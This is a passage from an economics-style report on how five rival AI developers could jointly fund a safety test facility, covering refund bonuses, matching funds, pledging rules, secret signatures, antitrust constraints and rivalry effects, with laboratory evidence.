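With a full refund, a developer that expects the others to hold back loses nothing by pledging, but it has no reason to pledge either. A fund can give it one by promising a refund bonus, an extra payment to everyone who pledged if the fund misses its target.

### How the contract works

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, starts from an ordinary assurance contract, a promise that binds only if enough others make it too. For example, if a town needs a dike to hold back a flood, the mayor might announce that work will begin only if everyone turns up. Nobody can waste effort or free-ride, but anyone who expects a neighbor to stay home may as well stay home too.

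In Tabarrok's solution, an organizer offers each of N people a contract. If at least K people accept, each accepter pays S, and if fewer do, each accepter receives F. Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract because accepting can be a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the others do.

Suppose the test facility needs pledges from all five developers (N = K = 5), each developer pays $100 million if all five pledge, and the bonus F is b.

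| What the other four do | Net gain from pledging | Net gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All pledge | $100 million | $0 |
| At least one refuses | b | $0 |

Pledging is better in both rows for any b above zero, so all five pledge and the organizer never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which prevents the bank runs that would force the insurer to pay.

Unanimity already rules out free-riding, so the bonus only breaks the tie in the second row, where an ordinary refund would leave a developer with zero whether or not it pledged. This matters most when pledging has a small cost. If a year in escrow costs each developer $5 million in lost interest, pledging to a failed fund loses money unless the bonus b is above $5 million.

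### When the fund can go ahead without everyone

Now suppose that four pledges are enough and that those who pledge share the cost equally.

| How many of the other four pledge | Net gain from pledging | Net gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | $100 million | $200 million |
| Three | $75 million | $0 |
| Two or fewer | b | $0 |

Pledging is no longer dominant, because a developer that expects all four rivals to pledge does better by refusing. Raising the bonus, b, doesn't change this, because the fund pays it only when it fails. Tabarrok shows that if nobody chooses at random, exactly K people accept in equilibrium and the rest free-ride, so the facility always gets built.

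If the developers can't agree on who stays out and each instead pledges with some probability, a $20 million bonus raises the fund's chance of success from 63 to 68 percent, and a $50 million bonus raises it to 73 percent.

Tabarrok, Cason and Zubrickas tested a similar game, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026). Owners decided whether to sell their assets to a buyer who needed several of them, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for willing sellers had raised sales by 35 percent and nearly doubled how often groups reached the threshold. That looks like a larger effect than the calculated one, but the calculation leaves out groups that would give up altogether without a bonus.

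Tabarrok shows that if only accepters can use the good, accepting is the better choice for any K, so excluding outsiders would make pledging the dominant choice again. But a developer shut out of the test facility would still benefit when the facility prevented accidents. If that benefit were worth $80 million, pledging would still be better, because it would yield $100 million. If the benefit were worth more than $100 million, the developer would again be tempted to free-ride. Exclusion would also reduce safety, because the outsider's models would go untested.

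### Bonuses that grow with the pledge

If developers can choose how much to pledge, a flat bonus could reward token pledges. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) instead makes the bonus proportional to the pledge. At a rate of 20 percent, a developer that pledges $100 million to a failed fund receives a $20 million bonus. When pledges are falling short, each developer can increase its bonus by pledging more, which pushes the total towards the target.

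The rate also limits how unequal the split can be. Suppose pledges total exactly $500 million and one developer pledges c, in millions of dollars. It gains 200 − c. If it cuts its pledge slightly, the fund fails and it receives a bonus of about rc, where r is the rate. It keeps its pledge only if 200 − c is at least rc, so c can be at most 200/(1 + r).

| Bonus rate | Most that a developer will pay | Largest possible bonus bill |
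|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | $0 |
| 20% | $167 million | $100 million |
| 60% | $125 million | $300 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $500 million |

If one developer pays nothing, the other four have to pay an average of $125 million each. They would refuse if the bonus for a failed fund were more than 60 percent of their pledges, so a large enough bonus counters greed as well as fear. But someone would have to guarantee more than $300 million to cover the bonuses.

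At 100 percent, only the equal split is left. If the developers gained different amounts from the facility, only a split in proportion to benefit would be left, by the same reasoning. Above 100 percent, no split satisfies everyone, and at least one developer gains by making the fund fail. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) gives a matching condition, that in equilibrium the group always gets the good if the total bonus does not exceed the good's net value. The test facility's net value is $500 million.

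### Testing the bonus

Cason and Zubrickas ran the first laboratory test of the bonus, in which people couldn't adjust their pledges as other pledges came in. Economists disagree about what it found. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok wrote that the bonus increased the provision of public goods. Li, Liu and Swallow (2021), in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, see no strong evidence that the bonus did better in general than an ordinary refund.

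The results were clearer when people could watch the total grow. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports an experiment in which groups of ten Purdue University students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, so the average step return was 2, the same as the test facility's. Students could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't withdraw, and everyone saw each pledge immediately. Two projects with different bonus rules always competed for their money. If a project failed, students got a full refund, and some projects added a 20 percent bonus, either on every pledge or only on pledges from the first minute.

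| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Projects that came within one person's reach | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time when they did | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Average bonus cost per project | – | 21 | 13 |

With the early bonus, the amount still missing typically became small enough for one student to profitably pay all of it at least a minute before the deadline. With the bonus available throughout, students tended to wait, and some projects failed as students rushed to pledge in the last seconds. The difference in success between the two bonus rules could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost much less. A six-month drive for the test facility could likewise pay bonuses only on pledges from the first three months.

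Smaller bonuses raised the success rate less. With an early bonus of 10 percent, the success rate was 49 percent. A fixed bonus of 3 for anyone who pledged at least 30 gave a rate of 50 percent, and doubling the bonus to 6 gave 63 percent. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, reports a gain of 20 percentage points "across the board", but the gains in the published experiment ranged from about 4 to 24 points.

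Li and colleagues tested a fixed "assurance payment", which people received after a failure if they had pledged at least the same amount. With a payment of 10, someone who pledged 10 would get back 20. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. Groups of five to seven students could fund up to six units of a good, each costing 10 per member, and the payments ranged from 10 to 18. The 222 students each played 15 rounds. Li and colleagues found that the payments significantly increased the chance of success and the group's total gain. A medium-sized payment worked best, on units worth clearly more than they cost. They think the payment also gave people an amount to aim for.

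The minimum pledge that qualifies for a fixed bonus therefore has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the test facility's fund paid a bonus to any developer that pledged at least $50 million. All five could pledge exactly that, leave the fund $250 million short and collect the bonus, and none would gain by changing its pledge alone. With a $100 million minimum, the developers couldn't all qualify without reaching the target.

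### Why some people still refused

In the failed projects, about 8 percent of students pledged nothing even with a bonus, compared with 22 percent without one. When someone at the talk asked Tabarrok why any students had refused to pledge, he had no firm answer.

Some of these students may have been acting sensibly. The projects didn't need all ten members, so a student who expected the others to reach the target did better by paying nothing. Students who valued the project at only 20 but pledged 30 to get a larger bonus risked a loss if the project succeeded. Success rates fell over the rounds, with or without a bonus, as students left more of their pledging to the final seconds. A fund that returns to the same five companies every year could run into similar delays.

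### Who risks paying the bonus

If b is $10 million and one developer refuses under the unanimity rule, the guarantor owes the other four $40 million and the facility is not built. The risk is greatest when the organizer has overestimated what the facility is worth. If it is worth only $60 million to each developer, Tabarrok's analysis implies that four would pledge and the fifth would refuse, so the fund would fail and the guarantor would have to pay the four.

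That risk can also make the bonus informative. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, had 168 students take turns as organizers and investors. Organizers knew whether their project was good, while investors usually didn't, and each project needed money from two investors. Organizers offered a bonus for 70 percent of good projects but only 31 percent of bad ones. Investors funded good projects 46 percent of the time when organizers chose whether to offer a bonus, and 17.5 percent when a computer assigned bonuses at random. These were private investments, so nobody could free-ride. Still, the result suggests that whoever produces the test facility's cost study should pay part of the bonus, because offering a bonus that someone else pays for entirely is weak evidence that they trust their own figures.

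Organizers with good projects earned $2.39 on average when they offered a bonus and $1.65 when they didn't, yet many didn't offer one. Cason and colleagues suspect that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle to wider use, though they acknowledge they may be missing practical constraints.

In the 2021 experiment, early bonuses could have paid for themselves. If the organizer had set a target of 300 for a project that cost 250 and kept the difference, it would have earned an average of 32 per project with early bonuses and 25 without, even after paying pledgers when projects failed. A fund that runs many drives could build a reserve this way, but a single drive for the test facility would need someone else to put up the money for these payments from the start.

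### Pledging in the hope of failure

A developer might pledge because it wants the bonus and expects the fund to fail. Suppose the facility is worth $60 million to one developer, which must pay $100 million if all five pledge. It then loses $40 million if the fund succeeds and receives the bonus if it fails. With a $10 million bonus, pledging is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance that all four rivals will pledge is below 20 percent. With a $100 million bonus, pledging is worthwhile at any chance below 71 percent. A small bonus therefore makes the problem less likely. Tabarrok, asked about people who pledge for the bonus and leave others paying for a project they never wanted, agreed that this could happen and said that it needed study.

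The five developers could also agree that one of them will refuse to pledge, so that the fund fails, the other four collect a total of 4b, and all five share the money. They gain $500 million between them if the fund succeeds, so b must stay below $125 million to make a staged failure worse for the group.

That limit assumes the developers won't build the facility after the fund fails. If they could collect the bonuses and then build it through a second fund, they would lose only what the delay cost them. If a year's delay costs the group $25 million, the limit on b falls to $6.25 million, which barely covers the $5 million in lost interest. The guarantor could prevent this by requiring developers to repay their bonuses if they fund a similar facility within three years. That would slightly discourage an honest second attempt, but with b at $10 million, the four developers would owe only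 $40 million on a project that gains the group $500 million.

### Who could offer the bonus

A philanthropist is probably the simplest guarantor. Li and colleagues compare the guarantor to a donor who offers a challenge grant. With b at $10 million, the philanthropist would set aside $40 million and get it all back if the fund succeeded. If the philanthropist valued success at $500 million, the developers' joint gain, the offer would be worth making if it raised the chance of success by 8 percentage points, even if any failure cost the philanthropist the full $40 million.

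A government could afford a much larger guarantee, and Li and colleagues describe an assurance payment as a possible form of public subsidy. But officials might struggle to defend paying some of the world's richest companies when the facility hasn't been built.

The developers could also finance the bonus themselves. Suppose each deposits $10 million before deciding whether to pledge. If the fund fails, those who refused forfeit their deposits to those who pledged, and if nobody pledged, everyone gets their deposit back. If one developer refuses, it loses $10 million and each of the others gains $2.5 million. Under the unanimity rule, each developer then does better by pledging, whatever the others do. The group would also gain nothing by staging a failure, because that would only move money between its members.

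Deposits would be hard to get because a developer that might refuse later has a reason not to make one. The organizer could return all the deposits unless all five arrived, but that would leave a smaller version of the original problem, with $10 million at stake instead of $100 million. None of these experiments tested such a scheme.

### Matching contributions instead

A sponsor could instead add money to what the developers give. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a version of this called quadratic financing for safety research. Its formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the result to get the project's total funding. The sponsor pays the difference between that total and the contributions. If five developers each gave $20 million, the project would get $500 million, with $400 million of it from the sponsor. If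 one developer gave $100 million alone, the sponsor would add nothing.

The table assumes a full refund and equal shares that just reach the target.

| Support from a sponsor | Each developer pays | Sponsor pays if the fund succeeds | Sponsor pays if one developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million refund bonus | $100 million | $0 | $40 million |
| One-for-one match | $50 million | $250 million | $0 |
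| Quadratic match | $20 million | $400 million | $0 |

Matching makes the facility far cheaper for the developers, but both reasons for holding back remain. Under the quadratic formula, four developers could complete the funding by giving $31 million each, so the fifth can still free-ride. There is also still an equilibrium in which nobody pays, because a lone contributor would have to supply the whole $500 million.

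Money up front seems to encourage donors. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to support a university campaign. Contributions rose nearly sixfold when the university said it already had 67 percent of the goal instead of 10 percent. Li and colleagues describe the evidence on matching as mixed, because matched money can also replace donations people would have made anyway.

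In Trout's proposal, the sponsor is a government, but the money comes from the developers. Each would pay a compulsory fee whenever it trained a model above a certain size, and the fee would depend on experts' estimates of the risk of disaster. Part of the revenue would top up the developers' voluntary contributions to safety research. The fee would prevent much of the free-riding, because a developer that gave nothing voluntarily would still have to pay it. Developers would also have a selfish reason to contribute, because research that lowered the estimated risk would lower their later fees.

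Quadratic financing is vulnerable to cheating. A developer that gives $20 million alone gets no match, but if it secretly splits the money equally among five shell companies, the formula raises the total to $100 million. Developers could also agree to support one another's favorite projects to attract public money. With only five contributors, a regulator might find it hard to tell such a deal from the cooperation the scheme is meant to encourage. Trout calls for defenses against both kinds of cheating and for more tests of the mechanism.

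The choice between a bonus and a match depends partly on what the money is for. A refund bonus suits the test facility, which has a known cost, so it is clear when pledges have fallen short. Matching is better for open-ended alignment research, which has no natural funding target and so nothing to trigger a bonus. Quadratic financing also lets developers influence, through their contributions, how public money is divided among competing research projects, whereas a refund bonus works best once everyone knows which project they want.

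## Using talk, pledges and the order of moves

Talk can sometimes have the same effect as refund bonuses and matching funds without anyone having to fund it, since a developer often holds back only because it doesn't know what the other four will do. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and bind nobody.

### When a promise keeps itself

Suppose again that the test facility agreement takes effect with four signatures, so that four signers gain $75 million each and a developer that stays out gains $200 million. If the developers don't talk beforehand, the agreement gets enough signatures 63 percent of the time, and each developer expects to gain about $63 million.

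Now suppose they meet first and draw lots to decide who stays out. Developer E wins, so everyone expects A, B, C and D to sign. The fund would now fail without A's signature, so A gains $75 million by signing and nothing by refusing. The same is true of B, C and D, while E has no reason to sign. Nobody has to enforce the plan, because each developer does best by following it if the others do. The fund succeeds every time, and each developer's expected gain before the draw is $100 million.

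But A to D would all rather be in E's place. Any of them could skip the draw and announce that it will never sign. If the others believe this, they do best to sign without that developer. If two developers announce this and neither backs down, the fund fails. So talk helps developers carry out a plan, but it also lets each of them bargain over who pays, at no cost.

In the linear version of the facility, a developer that expects the other four to keep their promises still loses 60 cents on every dollar it gives, so a selfish developer would promise to pay and then break the promise. Many people in the Vienna experiment on uncertain thresholds kept promises against their own interest, but players in Magdeburg mostly didn't.

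Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, tested the effect of discussion in a threshold game. Each member of a group of seven had $5 to keep or give away, and everyone received $10 if enough members gave. Groups that couldn't talk sometimes had too few givers to earn the $10. Groups that could talk chose exactly as many givers as they needed, for instance by drawing lots or asking for volunteers, and earned it.

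The payoffs explain why the named payers kept their word. A payer ended up with $10 and everyone else with $15, but a payer who backed out would have made the project fail and ended up with only $5. Naming the payers removed greed as a motive for backing out, because no payer could hope that someone else would contribute instead.

Five companies might not accept a lottery in which the losers pay $125 million each. They could take turns instead. E would pay nothing for the test facility but a larger share of the next joint project. Because E would only be promising to pay later, the other four would want the promise in a contract.

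### Why a yes or a no is rarely enough

Simpler messages have helped much less. In *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game with Private Information* (1991), Palfrey and Rosenthal gave each player one token to keep or contribute. As Feige notes, the value of keeping the token could differ between players, and each player knew only their own value. Before deciding, players could send a yes-or-no message about whether they meant to contribute, but these messages barely helped.

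A yes-or-no message leaves two problems unsolved. If all five developers say they are willing to sign an agreement that needs four, they still don't know which of them can stay out. And a developer that is willing to pay has a reason to say no, because its rivals might go ahead without it.

*How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games* (Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy, 2017) compared yes-or-no messages, numerical messages and free text chat in groups of three, where two players had to contribute. Only free chat led to significantly better outcomes. That fits the earlier experiment with groups of seven, since players who can write freely can propose who should contribute, and others can object.

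A survey asking five companies whether they support a joint test facility collects yes-or-no messages. A meeting about a draft that lists each company's payment would probably achieve more. Suggested payments help less as groups grow, but five is still a small group.

### Paying in turn

The developers could also pay one after another, each seeing what the others have already paid. Suppose each can pay any amount, cares only about its own balance and pays if it would exactly break even. Working backwards from the last developer's decision then gives the outcome.

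The fifth developer will pay whatever is missing, up to $200 million, because otherwise it loses the facility. The fourth knows this, so it pays only enough to reduce the gap to $200 million. Together, the last two can cover $400 million, which leaves $100 million for the third.

| Order | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $200 million |
| Second | $0 | $200 million |
| Third | $100 million | $100 million |
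| Fourth | $200 million | $0 |
| Fifth | $200 million | $0 |

The facility always gets built, though the split is very unequal. A refund makes no difference because nobody pays into a fund that fails.

*Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds* (Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf, 2009) found that groups did better when members contributed in sequence than all at once, whichever refund rule applied. A full refund clearly helped only when members contributed simultaneously. A fund that can't return contributions, such as engineers' time, therefore has a particular reason to collect them from one member at a time.

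People accept the unequal split less readily than the theory assumes. In *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-Level Public Goods*, Normann and Rau (2015) had pairs play a threshold game. Second movers often punished first movers who gave less than half of the threshold, but moving in turn still led to significantly better provision and earnings than moving simultaneously.

The less a developer contributes, the less a rival loses by punishing it with a refusal to pay the rest. Suppose two developers want a $200 million facility that is worth $200 million to each. If the first pays only $20 million, the second would gain just $20 million by paying the rest, so refusing costs it only that much. If the first pays $80 million, refusing costs the second $80 million. A developer that moves early and pays very little is betting that its rivals won't give up a small gain to punish it.

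Fixing every share at $100 million avoids this. If there is no refund and all five developers must pay, the first has to be 84 percent sure that each of the other four will pay. The second has to be 79 percent sure of each of the remaining three, the third 71 percent and the fourth 50 percent. The fifth takes no risk. The developer that trusts its rivals most should therefore go first, and the one that trusts them least should go last. The contract should fix the shares before anyone pays, because otherwise the last developer could demand a discount.

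Companies sometimes move in turn even when no rule requires it. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators and OpenAI said it would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Pledges that can only go up

When contributors pay in turn, someone still has to pay a whole share first. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling considered two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross only if the other did too. He suggested that they could alternate small gifts, so that neither would ever have given much more than the other.

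Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues tested this idea with Arizona students in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*. Groups of five had 90 seconds per round to move tokens into a group account while watching one another's contributions change. In half of the groups, members could raise their contributions but not lower them. Over ten rounds, contributions held roughly steady in those groups and fell in the groups where members could also take tokens back. Some members of the latter groups put in large amounts and removed them in the last few seconds, apparently to lure others into giving.

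In a second experiment, members saw only the lowest or only the highest contribution in their group. Contributions rose over time only when members could see the lowest one and couldn't reduce their own. Under those rules, three of the five groups ended above 75 percent of the maximum and the other two ended below 10 percent. In one of those two, a member gave nothing in seven of the ten rounds, and everyone could see that the lowest contribution stayed at zero.

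This was a linear game with no threshold, so the results show how people respond to gradual commitment but not how often a threshold fund would succeed. For the test facility, the rule might let each developer add $10 million at a time to an escrow account but never get more than $10 million ahead of the lowest contributor, so that no developer would have much more at stake than its rivals. But one stubborn developer could hold up all the others, as a stubborn player did in the laboratory, so the fund would need a deadline after which the others could continue without that developer.

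A stronger kind of pledge binds everyone. Kurzban and colleagues describe experiments by Chen and Komorita (1994) in which a pledge committed either only the person who made it or everyone in the group to contribute the pledged amount. Under the group rule, people contributed 73 percent of what they had, compared with 36 percent when pledges bound only their makers. An agreement works in much the same way if each developer pays $100 million only when all the others do.

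### Signatures that stay secret until enough people sign

A public pledge can harm a developer even if it never pays. Its investors may see an expense that rivals have avoided, and its customers may wonder what it knows about the dangers of its own models. Its rivals may respond by offering less. These effects can persist after a refund because people still know who pledged.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) proposes a "social assurance contract". People send signed endorsements to a custodian, who publishes all the names together if enough people sign and otherwise keeps them private. Cashman intends it for whistleblowers, union organizers and people who sign controversial public letters.

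*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026), a companion paper by Cashman, has a worked example that fits five developers. Suppose A is willing to pledge openly by itself. B will do so only if the list has at least two names, including its own, C only if it has at least three, and D and E only if it has five. If they sign in public, B joins A and then C joins them, but D and E stay out because either would be only the fourth name. If D and E sign in secret instead, the custodian can release both names at once, which brings the list to five and meets everyone's condition.

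The gain can be large even when the fund gives a full refund. Suppose that all five developers must pledge and that a developer publicly known to have backed a failed fund would lose $50 million in business. To pledge in public, a developer must be 76 percent sure that each rival will pledge too. If a custodian holds the pledges and there is a 10 percent chance that the names leak after a failure, the expected loss from a failure falls to $5 million and the confidence needed falls to 47 percent.

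Secrecy doesn't reduce greed, because if four signatures are enough, a developer can still stay out and hope that the others sign. It also hides who refused, so journalists and employees can't put pressure on the holdout. And it gives up the advantage of having developers move in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones have done. A designer has to judge whether the developers worry more about standing alone in public or about paying for others.

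Cashman's analysis also assumes a committed core of people who will sign whatever others do, and it requires signing to be only a small burden. The contract helps only if larger groups are safer, and otherwise just adds trouble. Even when the contract helps, its advantage may be modest. In one of Cashman's examples, which rates conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, people speak openly once conditions exceed 0.643 and sign the secret contract once conditions exceed 0.618.

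Signers may also back out after publication. Cashman proposes requiring extra signatures, but a fund that needs all five developers cannot get any extras. Such a fund could instead ask developers to send their money with their signatures, so that the custodian releases the names and the payments together.

These results come from a mathematical model, and Cashman describes experiments that could test it. The closest evidence so far is an experiment Cashman cites by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in which students voted on a contentious question about college sports. Their willingness to let others see their votes depended on how many people agreed with them. Companies may weigh exposure quite differently than students do.

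### What rivals may lawfully discuss

Competing companies can't talk as freely as students in a laboratory, because antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). They judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits in each case.

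Agreeing on who would do what worked well in the groups of seven, but it is the most legally risky kind of talk when rival developers are discussing how fast to release products. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that coordinated limits on new models could look like an agreement to restrict output, which may be illegal per se.

Legal caution already prevents some conversations between developers. Just Security cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left company lawyers with less to rely on. The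 Just Security writers helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but they acknowledge that rivalry also keeps companies from working together.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that his company could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three rivals were already working on safety steps.

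The two positions are compatible if they concern different conversations. Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Agreeing on a pace carries the greatest legal risk, and plenty of other safety work carries less. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

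### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They say that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged agreement took place in public, through Amodei's essay and approving replies that other AI leaders posted the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also point to a July statement signed by senior employees at several companies.

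The plaintiffs object to agreements between rivals. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. September news reports of the filing mention no ruling, and no court is known to have accepted the claim.

Even an unproven claim matters to a designer because it shows how a plaintiff could use cheap talk as evidence. A conditional promise such as "We will slow down if you do" helps a group coordinate, but a plaintiff can present it as half of an agreement. The case also supports the point in Just Security that friendly guidance from federal agencies wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

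### Keeping research apart from slowdowns

The debate over an antitrust exemption has mostly been about slowing product releases. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

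One expert objected that companies defending a slowdown would have to argue that the gain in safety makes up for the loss of competition, and that a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers arguably rules out that defense. Another expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

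A joint test facility is easier to defend, because the five developers could pay for it and still compete as hard as before on price, quality and speed. It may also qualify for protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture under the Act generally owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case, instead of three times the damages. According to Just Security, the notification process is mostly unavailable for AI security work, because researchers need to share urgent findings without a formal contract. But a $500 million facility would have a contract, and its planners could wait months for a business review letter.

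The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, makes a similar distinction. It would protect companies that share information or assistance in good faith to reduce certain serious AI risks. "Assistance" covers software, hardware, data, staff and "other resources", which could plausibly include money for a test facility. Companies could also agree to delay models, but only after sending the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. In both cases, they would have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose.

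Some features that help a fund succeed could still cause legal trouble, because the bill's protection for sharing information doesn't cover boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Splitting the cost by revenue or benefit would require commercially sensitive figures, so each developer should give its figures to an independent accountant who tells each developer only what it owes. Shutting out developers that didn't pay would reduce free-riding, but an excluded rival might call it a boycott. An open offer to join later at a fair price would weaken that complaint.

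Secret signatures also need care. Cashman's contract is based on the assumption that signers are safer in larger groups, but regulators may worry more about an agreement among all five leading developers than one between two. The developers could show regulators the contract before anyone signs and keep only the names secret.

The easiest mistake would be to let the research agreement also delay model releases. If the five developers promised not to release any model until it had spent three months at the facility, they would be adding a limit on products to a plan for sharing costs. They might have good safety reasons for this promise, but a court that struck it down could disrupt the funding too. Any agreement about release dates therefore belongs in a separate contract with its own legal review.

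## Keeping rivals from free-riding or withdrawing

In most threshold experiments, players who keep their money gain only that money. But a developer that keeps its $100 million can spend it on a more capable model and take customers from the rivals that paid for the test facility. That makes free-riding more attractive and gives a developer that has already joined the fund a reason to leave.

### Adding rivalry to the example

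Suppose a developer loses L dollars for every dollar by which its net spending on shared safety work exceeds its rivals' average, and gains L dollars for every dollar by which it falls below that average. Net spending means spending after any refund. If the facility opens, a developer that paid c comes out ahead by:

v − c − L × (c − rivals' average net spending)

One developer's rivalry loss is always another's gain, so the five together still gain $500 million if they build the facility. The calculations below are an illustration, not a published result. They use L = 1.2, which is invented like the other numbers in the example. Nobody seems to have measured L for AI companies.

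Start with a fund that needs all five developers and gives no refund, and suppose four have each paid $100 million. If the fifth pays too, all five have spent the same amount, so nobody loses ground and it gains $100 million. If it keeps its money, the project fails and each of its rivals has wasted $100 million, which is worth 1.2 × 100 = $120 million to it. It does better by letting the project fail, even though it wants the facility and knows that its payment would complete it. A pivotal developer pays its share only if v − c is larger than Lc, which means:

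v > c(1 + L)

In the example, the right-hand side is $220 million and the facility is worth only $200 million.

This motive is neither fear nor greed. The fifth developer profits because its rivals have wasted their money.

A full refund removes that profit. If the fifth developer refuses, the other four get their money back and nobody gains an advantage, so the fifth contributes whenever v > c, however large L is. Refunds therefore matter more among rivals than among the students in the experiments, who lost nothing when another player came out ahead.

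Now suppose that m of the n developers pay c each, with a full refund if the fund fails. The average spending of a payer's rivals is c(m − 1)/(n − 1), so the payer has outspent them by c(n − m)/(n − 1). If it refuses, the fund fails and everyone is back at zero. It therefore pays only if:

v > c(1 + L(n − m)/(n − 1))

Without a refund, the condition is v > c(1 + L) for any m, because a developer's refusal doesn't change what its rivals have already spent. The table shows how strong rivalry can be before a pivotal developer refuses.

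| Number of payers | Share | Highest L without a refund | Highest L with a full refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $100 million | 1.0 | No limit |
| Four | $125 million | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Three | $167 million | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With four payers, a full refund and L = 1.2, each payer gains $200 million from the facility, spends $125 million and loses $37.5 million to rivalry, for a net gain of $37.5 million. The free-rider gains the same $200 million plus $150 million in competitive advantage, or $350 million. If the developers name the four payers in advance, each of the four still does better by paying. But the difference between paying and staying out has grown from $125 million to more than $300 million, so the developers would fight much harder over who stays out.

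If they can't settle that and each signs with the same probability, the fund gets enough signatures only 7 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when L is zero. The case for requiring all five to sign is therefore much stronger among rivals. Without rivalry, unanimity does better only if each developer's chance of refusing for unrelated reasons is below about 9 percent. With L = 1.2 and a full refund, that limit rises to about 41 percent.

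The size of L depends on whether contributing to the facility takes anything away from a developer's work on capabilities. A company that can easily raise another $100 million can give that much to a safety fund without slowing this work much, so its L may be close to zero. It can't quickly replace experienced researchers or scarce computing power, so L is probably higher when a fund asks for those, which is another reason for a fund to ask for cash.

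### A race between two people

The rivalry loss assumes that developers respond to one another's progress. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for such responses among 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more points in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

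The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but could also lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

The data did not support either of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses, which were that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

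They then looked for other patterns, and the most reliable was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Among participants who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

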